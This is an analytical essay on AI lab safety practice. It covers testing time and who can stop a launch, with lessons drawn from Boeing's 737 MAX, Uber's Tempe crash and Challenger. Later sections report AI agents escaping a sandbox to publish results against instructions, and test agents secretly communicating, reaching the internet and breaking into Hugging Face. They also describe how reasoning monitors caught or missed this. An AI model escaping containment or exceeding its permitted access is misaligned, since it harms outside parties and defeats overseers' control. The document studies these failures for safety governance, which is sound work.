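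OpenAI had described its arrangements more favourably eight months earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company says that it gives testers early versions of its models, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and that it offers all of them payment, which never depends on the results, or help with computing costs. It also describes a review lasting several weeks, in which outside experts checked its methods for testing a model that anyone would be able to download. But it does not promise testers a minimum amount of time.

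Testing can be short even without a deadline. METR spent roughly one working day per model getting the best performance out of several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, less than it had spent on some earlier models. The DeepSeek and Qwen models were already public, so METR had no launch deadline to meet. Outside testers have limited staff and many models to examine, and a later release date would not necessarily solve either problem.

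Shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, before public release. Testing a model throughout its training would address more of this danger. It would also leave less testing for the end of the schedule, when an overrun could leave no time for it.

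### Faster testing or less testing

OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable. A five-day test can do as much as a 180-day test if it gets through 36 times as much work each day. This is possible when the test consists of many separate runs, because a lab with enough chips can do thousands at once. It is harder when experts have to judge the answers, or when researchers have to fine-tune the model and study the results before deciding what to try next. Even if automation finds faults sooner, engineers still need time to fix them.

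METR's work on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, suggests that one way to tell whether testing stopped too soon is to check whether scores were still rising. A few improvements to the scaffold raised the model's performance substantially, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do. If scores are still rising quickly when time runs out, the final score mostly reflects how far the testers got. More days would probably add little once several further attempts have made no difference.

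| Evidence | Suggests faster testing | Suggests less testing |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs and expert hours | As many as before | Fewer than before |
| Dangers covered | The earlier ones and any new ones | Slow or expensive tests dropped |
| Scores at the end | No longer rising | Still rising |
| Version tested | The one released | An earlier one, with no check for differences |
| Serious faults found late | Fixed before launch | Left for a later update |

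On this evidence, OpenAI's testing in 2025 probably became faster but less thorough. Automation plausibly allowed more runs per day, but OpenAI reportedly did not run fine-tuning tests on its newer models, and running other tests more often would not make up for that. OpenAI's answer about checkpoints could be correct, and outsiders could check it if the company ran the same tests on both versions and published the difference in results.

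There seems to be no public record of how long evaluators had with each major model released in 2026, so the testers' accounts are not enough to establish a trend in testing time. Labs could publish when testers received the final version, how much computing power they had and which tests they did not finish. The number of testing days alone would be misleading, because a lab could double it by giving testers an unfinished model earlier and then changing the model before release.

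## Who has the authority to stop a launch

Test results make a product safer only if someone can act on them. At some firms, reviewers can advise against a launch but cannot stop it. At others, they have the formal authority to stop it but would damage their careers by using it.

### Four tests of a binding review

A binding review needs a threshold for stopping the launch that is written down before the results come in. Without one, managers can decide that a bad result is good enough, much as NASA's managers did with the foam loss of October 2002.

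The reviewer should not report to the manager responsible for launching on time. A manager who sets the reviewer's pay can influence the review without giving an improper order, because the reviewer already knows which answer the manager wants.

The default also has to be "no", so that the launch waits until the evidence shows that the product meets the threshold. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a firm reviews 100 products, 10 of them dangerous, with these results:

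| Result of the review | Dangerous products | Safe products |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | 4 | 0 |
| Unclear | 5 | 20 |
| Apparently safe | 1 | 70 |

If the firm launches everything that its reviewers have not shown to be dangerous, it launches six dangerous products. If it launches only products that appear safe, it launches one dangerous product but delays 20 safe ones while it runs more tests. Managers who dislike a default of "no" are therefore often right about a particular product.

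Finally, the review has to come early enough. Changing a design on paper costs much less than changing it after customers have placed orders, so a late reviewer faces much more resistance. The review also has to come before the product can hurt anyone, which may be well before it goes on sale.

### The certification of the 737 MAX

Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX without a certificate from the FAA, so the aircraft apparently faced a binding review. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating how it passed. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

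Boeing wanted to compete with Airbus's A320neo without making airlines retrain their pilots in simulators. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options. The programme's chief engineer called avoiding simulator training a "design objective". Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA made its decision.

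In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS, the software that could push the aircraft's nose down, as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. One of them was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee allowed to act on the FAA's behalf. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny. The FAA's thresholds were written down, but Boeing had a good deal of influence over which ones applied.

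In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had no duty to share the documents.

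MCAS became more dangerous in March 2016, when two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let the software move the horizontal stabiliser, the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down, at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

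MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS. A representative raised the issue of faulty readings again after a test flight in June 2016, but Boeing colleagues discounted the concern. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign.

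Michael Teal, the chief engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign. He told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had struggled with it. He relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally worked for him. After the aircraft's first flight in 2016, Boeing gave him restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

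On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off and killed 157, bringing the total to 346. Poor maintenance and communication contributed to the first crash. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before, and the crew of the previous flight had not reported how they had handled the same problem. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical faults before its last flight.

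### Why the FAA did not stop the 737 MAX

The authorised representatives reported to Boeing, so the FAA's review was not independent. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these figures while certification was still under way, although they may not reflect the views of those who did not respond.

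A written requirement can achieve little when nobody enforces it, as another fault in the 737 MAX shows. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and by the time of the Lion Air crash Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but its acting head later confirmed that Boeing had been required to make it work.

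The FAA could still have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people, if MCAS was not fixed. If the fleet flew for 30 years and the crashes were spread evenly, about 0.2 would be expected in the five months between the first crash and the second. The true figure was probably much lower because the fleet was still small, but even a tenth of 0.2 would mean a 2% chance of a crash killing nearly 200 people.

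The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. In effect, it allowed flights by default and required proof of danger to stop them. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, better enforcement alone would not have prevented the crashes. Barkett and colleagues similarly conclude that an organisation can complete every safety process and still have a disaster. They want reviewers to have the power to halt a launch, with no override for managers who are under pressure to ship. They also want managers to answer safety objections in writing, which would have made it harder for Boeing to leave the question about the single sensor unresolved.

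### Boeing after the crashes

Congress ordered an independent panel to examine Boeing's safety management and the FAA's practice of delegating work to the company. The panel conducted over 250 interviews and reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents. In 2024, it found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture (FAA, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*). Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but they were complex and kept changing, and many employees were confused about their role in them.

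Boeing had by then reorganised the unit that did the FAA's work, leaving managers fewer opportunities to interfere. The panel thought this was an improvement, but it found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed (sent home without pay) when work is short. The reviewers were therefore still not fully independent. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted them all.

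On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after the Alaska Airlines flight left Portland, Oregon. The plug filled an unused exit in the fuselage. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the four bolts needed to hold the plug in place had been missing before the flight.

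Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug in September 2023 to repair rivets, without creating the required record. Someone closed it the next day, when none of the specialists assigned to that task were at work. Without a record, no inspector checked the plug, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Investigators never found out who closed it, and they said that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

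Boeing had a written procedure and an inspection, but the inspection took place only if someone had filled in a form. If no one had, the aircraft continued down the production line without the inspection. If the default had been to hold the aircraft, Boeing would have needed evidence that every door plug was secure before delivering it, and a missing form would have caused a delay.

The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately. It also found that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing address repeated failures of this kind. The accident concerned manufacturing rather than design, so it is only indirect evidence about who could stop a launch. But it happened almost five years after the second crash, when Boeing was under unusually close public scrutiny, which suggests that a disaster is not enough to make a firm's reviews effective.

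### Uber's test car in Tempe

Unlike Boeing, which had reviewers who lacked independence, Uber's self-driving unit had almost no reviewers. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 45 mph. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At that speed the car would cover about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard could have stopped in about 60 metres. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator was looking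 at her phone until about a second before the impact.

Uber had removed or disabled several safeguards that might have helped. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. When a crash became unavoidable, Uber's software could not brake hard to soften it and relied on the operator to do so. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. If two operators each look away 10% of the time, independently, both are looking away only 1% of the time. In practice they might distract each other, but a second operator could also have told the first to put the phone down.

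Each of these changes made the others more dangerous, because they all made safety depend more on one person's attention. A reviewer with a written safety threshold could have checked whether the car still met it after each change. Uber's unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and the NTSB found that it also lacked staff with a background in safety management. It had no adequate procedure for assessing risks, so managers could apparently remove a safeguard without anyone having to show that the remaining ones were enough.

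No outside body provided the missing review. The federal road safety regulator had published three versions of a policy on automated vehicles, but none included a method for evaluating a self-driving system. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

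After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available again during tests, which suggests it could have kept them on all along. The company told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own estimate, and it is better evidence about the old software's failings than about whether the company would now stop a dangerous test.

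### Stop rules in AI safety frameworks

When OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their safety frameworks, US law did not require a certificate for a new AI model, the way it does for a new airliner. The companies' own rules therefore had to take the place of a binding review.

The version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 set written thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model at the "High" level needed sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. Deciding whether safeguards are sufficient requires judgement, so the strictness of a threshold depends on who applies it.

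At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he chose had the authority to stop a launch. A Safety Advisory Group of employees examined the evidence and made a recommendation, but the company's leaders could reject it, and the board could reverse their decision. Under Anthropic's late-2024 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead, and they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the officer at the time.

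Neither arrangement was independent, because the people who made the final decision were also responsible for the company's commercial success. The boards could intervene, but only if they were well informed and willing to confront the chief executive. An outside reviewer would not fully solve this problem. Barkett and colleagues note that people mostly learn to evaluate frontier models by building them, so the expertise is concentrated inside the labs. A regulator could therefore depend on a lab's staff much as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

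OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer released a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that this had happened, to announce the change, to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the competitor. It reasoned that the competitor's release would already have raised the danger to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could no longer reduce that danger as much.

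This argument depends on how bad the competitor's safeguards are. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of them. If a competitor offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 1,000 can succeed whatever OpenAI does. But if the competitor stops half of those who try, and success with one model does not predict success with the other, the numbers are different:

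| OpenAI's safeguards stop | Succeed with OpenAI's model | Then succeed with the competitor's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 475 | 525 |
| 60% | 400 | 300 | 700 |

If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to 60%, they would still be more protective than the competitor's, but 175 more people would succeed. OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk should rule this out. However, there would be no increase if the same skilled people could get past both companies' safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge which assumption was closer to the truth, and it would have a commercial reason to prefer the one that showed no increase.

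The argument also applies only to misuse. If the danger is that a model acts harmfully on its own, a competitor's unsafe model does not make OpenAI's less dangerous.

Anthropic's earlier policy came closer to a default of "no", because the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next models. Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

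Anthropic's reason is plausible if its competitors really would continue and if its own presence at the frontier makes them safer. The second condition is hard to check, and any lab can believe it about itself. The exception could also apply most of the time, because Amodei has said the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the racing model described earlier, the leader takes the greatest risk when its lead is narrow.

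An unconditional pledge has limited value, though, if the company would drop it as soon as keeping it became expensive. By stating its exception openly, Anthropic at least told outsiders not to rely on a pause. It has delayed work voluntarily since then, but it no longer promises to stop when it reaches a threshold, so nobody can hold it to doing so.

### Dangers before public release

Uber had not released a self-driving car to the public when its test car killed Herzberg, so even a perfect review just before commercial launch would have come too late to save her. At AI labs, a pre-launch review would likewise come too late to prevent harm during training, testing or internal use.

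An AI model inside a lab may have more opportunity to do harm than the public version. Staff may give it access to private code and company computers, and may run it without the filters and monitoring that protect the public. They sometimes have good reasons for this. For example, testers will learn little about how well a model can carry out a cyberattack if a filter makes it refuse. But such a test runs the model at its full abilities with the fewest safeguards, so it needs a strong barrier between the model and the outside world.

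Some of these barriers failed in 2026. According to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A review of the public release would not have prevented either incident, even if independent reviewers had refused to approve the models.

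Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the labs may not have gone through much safety testing. He thought running them without cyber safeguards may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though Gioino notes that he did not cite a specific case. He also said the evaluations labs publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. If evaluators test a chatbot with filters but staff run the same model as an agent without filters, a good result for the chatbot is little evidence of how the agent will behave.

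The amount of internal use can make even a very rare failure likely. Suppose a lab runs 30,000 agents, each taking 100 actions a day, and one action in 100 million causes a serious breach. The agents take 3 million actions a day, or 270 million in the three months before release. The expected number of breaches is 2.7, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−2.7) ≈ 93%

Better monitoring could lower this chance, and a lab could also run fewer agents until it had more evidence that they were safe. A review that began only at the end of the three months would be too late for either step.

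OpenAI's 2025 framework dealt with part of this problem. It covered important agents that the company used only internally, and its rule for Critical models applied during development. But a model below the Critical level can still break into another company's systems if testers remove its safeguards and the test environment fails to contain it. The lab would need a separate requirement for running the test, such as evidence that the model cannot reach the internet, and someone outside the research team would need the power to refuse permission for it.

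Labs could require such checks before a large training run, before staff begin using a model widely and before any test without safeguards. A full release review of every experiment would greatly slow research, including safety research. A lab could reasonably require less evidence when a model runs briefly on an isolated computer than when thousands of copies can reach the internet. It would have to write down that distinction beforehand, or a hurried research team could decide that its own experiment was harmless.

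## How a run of successes lowers the safety standard

Even a safety threshold that a firm wrote down in advance can weaken, because each exception that causes no harm makes the next one easier to defend. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance and traced it through the history of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

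### From anomaly to baseline

In Vaughan's account, the process starts when a product does something its designers did not intend. Engineers investigate and find an explanation that makes it seem tolerable, so managers accept it for one flight. It happens again without disaster. Engineers then start comparing each new case with the damage earlier flights survived instead of with the original design. Anyone who wants to stop a launch now has to show why this flight would end differently.

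Challenger's weak point was the joints between the segments of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, and the design assumed the gas would not damage them. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, gas eroded nearly a fifth of one ring's thickness on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. A year later NASA stopped counting the second ring as a dependable backup, which meant a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA granted the joint a waiver and continued shuttle flights.

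When erosion reappeared in early 1984, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In tests, a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 inches. Erosion that the design had ruled out became acceptable up to the calculated maximum, which left a margin of about 6%. In April 1985 gas burned right through a ring in a different type of joint and damaged its backup. NASA formally barred further launches until engineers had resolved the problem, but the manager of the booster project waived that restriction for every later flight, including Challenger's.

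A limit based on past experience tends to rise even if the product stays the same. Suppose damage varies randomly between flights, and a firm accepts any amount that it has already survived. The chance that flight n does more damage than all the flights before it is 1/n. If the firm raises its limit each time it survives a new record, the expected number of increases over 24 flights is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/24 ≈ 2.8

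The firm would therefore relax its standard almost three times, and each time it could point to a successful flight as the reason.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rings would not seal and argued against the launch in an emergency teleconference with NASA. On the coldest earlier launch the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past some of them. The engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least that warm.

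NASA's booster managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and told NASA it could launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, later testified that his side had ended up trying to prove the joint would fail, but could not. Barkett and colleagues attribute this reversal of the burden of proof to a launch schedule that had already slipped several times.

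The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. They compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all three launches below 61°F (16°C) and on only 4 of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there was about a 2% chance that the seven flights with damage would include all three of the coldest.

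This calculation would not have been necessary if NASA had required evidence that the launch was safe. No shuttle had flown with rings anywhere near freezing, so nobody could have shown that they would seal.

### Good faith or a gamble

Vaughan argues that the people who approved the launch believed it was safe. They had followed NASA's procedures at every step, including for the waivers, and Thiokol's own engineers had accepted ring damage on earlier flights. Even a manager who considered only costs would have had good reason to wait. If losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as costly as a day's delay, launching makes sense only if waiting would reduce the chance of a loss by less than 0.1 percentage points.

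The Rogers Commission was harsher, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers on the call, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives. The managers who overruled the engineers therefore knew that specialists thought the danger was serious.

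Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is no reason to feel safe about the next. He left open whether managers believed their own optimistic figures or produced them for outsiders.

These accounts are easier to reconcile if they apply to different periods. Gradual drift in good faith convincingly explains how NASA came to tolerate O-ring erosion between 1981 and 1984. It explains less about the night before the Challenger launch, when managers heard an explicit warning about conditions that no earlier flight had tested. Even then, a manager who knowingly took a risk probably thought it was small, because all 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely.

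### How little 24 successes prove

Challenger was the 25th shuttle flight. If each flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the upper limit on p is approximately 3/n. For 24 flights, the approximate limit is 12.5% and the exact limit is 11.7%. NASA's record therefore ruled out a loss rate much above one in nine, but not any lower rate.

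Feynman reported that estimates within NASA ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The 24 successes could hardly distinguish between them:

| True chance of losing a shuttle | Chance of 24 flights without a loss | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 97% |
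| 1 in 10 | 8% | More than 99.9% |

Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the first flight should have given the managers' figure only a 56% chance after the 24th. Supporting the managers' figure from experience alone would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years.

The shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. This rate is close to the engineers' estimate and practically rules out the managers'. But it is only a rough measure of the danger in 1986, since NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, and Columbia was lost for a different reason.

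The calculation also counts every safe return as an equally good result. Seven of the 24 flights had come back with damage to the rings between booster segments. If those seven are the relevant trials, their safe returns rule out only failure rates above about 35% for a flight with damage. The same problem affects any safety claim based on a clean record, including claims based on the road-test mileage that self-driving firms report.

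### The same mechanisms in AI labs

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind normalization of deviance. The first is production pressure. The second is false assurance from past success, which makes the absence of disaster look like evidence of safety. The third is structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's terms, which means that the division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Fourth, independent oversight erodes as regulators come to trust the firms they regulate. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* claims that all four are now operating at once in frontier AI labs.

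Production pressure is the easiest to confirm because testers have described shrinking evaluation periods. There is less evidence for false assurance. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. This is plausible, but they don't identify any decision in which a lab weakened a safeguard because an earlier release had gone well. Labs have also added safeguards as their models improved, which is the opposite of what false assurance would predict.

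Oversight of AI labs does not fit the pattern well. The Federal Aviation Administration had authority over Boeing for decades before it came to depend on the company's staff. AI labs have never had a regulator like that, so there was little independent oversight to erode. A regulator that had grown too trusting would need more distance from the firms, but AI would first need a regulator with some authority.

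Barkett and colleagues chose three thoroughly investigated disasters (Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX) as their historical evidence, so it shares the main weakness of accident inquiries. Suppose 200 organisations let their standards drift and four of them have a disaster. A researcher who studies only those four will find drift every time, although it led to disaster in only 2% of cases. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

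A 2023 review of 33 studies found consistent signs of drift away from safety standards in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review covered research that had applied the idea of normalization of deviance, so this finding is not surprising. A better test would follow organisations with similar products from the start and record which ones relaxed their standards before anyone knew which would have accidents.

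AI labs may have an advantage over NASA because their staff discuss organisational failure openly and many of them study AI risk for a living. But AI researchers often disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is dangerous at all, whereas an engineer can measure how much of a rubber ring has burned away. This makes it easier for labs to treat a new danger as a familiar one.

### Warnings from a long-running model

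OpenAI's record in 2026 is the most detailed available test of these ideas. That spring, the company gave some staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model kept trying to get round restrictions where earlier models would have given up. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published them on a public website.

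OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer and added a monitor that could halt a session. When staff replayed earlier failures with the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access. This looks more like learning than normalization, because OpenAI paused access in response to the failures rather than lowering its standard to accommodate them.

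OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the model was used and how reliable the monitor was. If the monitor catches a fraction d of serious incidents, n sessions without an alert put the upper limit on the true rate at about

3/(n·d)

With 300 sessions and a monitor that catches half of all incidents, the upper limit on the serious incident rate is 2%. At that rate, 10,000 more sessions could include 200 serious incidents.

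OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked other agents under test to a break-in at Hugging Face. An internal research prototype mainly drove the break-in, and it may or may not have been related to the long-running model.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a dated account of what staff knew and decided:

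| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
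| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym tests and, the next day, told Hugging Face that its agents might be responsible |

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, roughly six weeks after the team's first sighting and two weeks after the decision not to stop the test. OpenAI didn't notice the break-in until six days after it ended.

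Several organisational controls were missing. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though other staff had seen it. This is an example of structural secrecy. Nobody needed to hide the message board from these leaders, because each group could deal with its own part of the problem without learning what the others had found.

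OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when OpenAI replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well the system would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. It still suggests that monitoring the company largely had already could have given it a day's warning.

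The tests made misbehaviour more likely. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI also later found in its training records that a run contributing to the prototype had increasingly rewarded attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system.

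OpenAI also lacked clear rules on which signs of misbehaviour staff had to escalate, who could stop a test and who could approve restarting it. It interrupted its cybersecurity tests in early July but resumed them after closing the routes it had found. That restart mattered at least as much as the failure to stop on 27 June. If approval had required evidence that the agents could no longer reach the internet or one another, somebody would have had to ask how the agents had been doing this and who else had noticed.

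### Drift or a late response

The decision of 27 June resembles the moment in Vaughan's account when managers accept an anomaly for one more flight. Responders knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had approved, but the test continued. If the same staff had already allowed work to continue after several similar alerts, that pattern would be strong evidence of drift. A single decision could also have been an ordinary misjudgement by people who did not understand what they were seeing.

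The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* further supports the idea of drift. Months before the incident, two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no extra protection followed. The newspaper saw the messages, so this is better evidence than recollection alone. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took all security concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

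If the report is right, OpenAI's leaders knowingly accepted the gap in monitoring and gave the schedule as their reason. But a launch date cannot directly explain every later decision, since OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype behind most of the intrusion. Haste could still have affected the prototype if the company rushed all its tests.

The timescale is a reason to doubt that this was the kind of drift Vaughan described. NASA's engineers studied O-ring damage for more than four years, recorded it and formally declared it acceptable. At OpenAI, less than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the problem and the break-in, and different people saw different parts of it. There is no sign that anyone reviewed the whole pattern and declared it safe.

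David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency before leaving, calls the company's approach reactive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He argues that fixing problems once they emerge practically guarantees failures. That fits the events of early July, when OpenAI repaired the damage within two days and carried on.

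Responding late can become normal. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had stopped, repaired and restarted its long-running model, apparently with success. If that experience made staff more comfortable about restarting the cybersecurity tests, then a run of successful repairs had lowered the standard for resuming work. OpenAI's reports are consistent with this but do not establish it.

The published record points more strongly to a late and fragmented response than to full normalization of deviance. OpenAI had a rule that the agents should stay off the internet, but no settled rule about what to do when they went online. Barkett and colleagues observe that common practice becomes the baseline where no mature standard exists, which may describe OpenAI in June better than the gradual loosening of an established rule. But the production pressure and structural secrecy they warn about were present.

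Besides pausing training, OpenAI has since changed its default response to its monitor's most serious alerts. Responders are now expected to halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Thiokol's engineers needed before the shuttle launch. In September the monitoring system flagged another model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That response was much faster than the one in July, but a single success is a weak basis for confidence, as it was with the shuttle.

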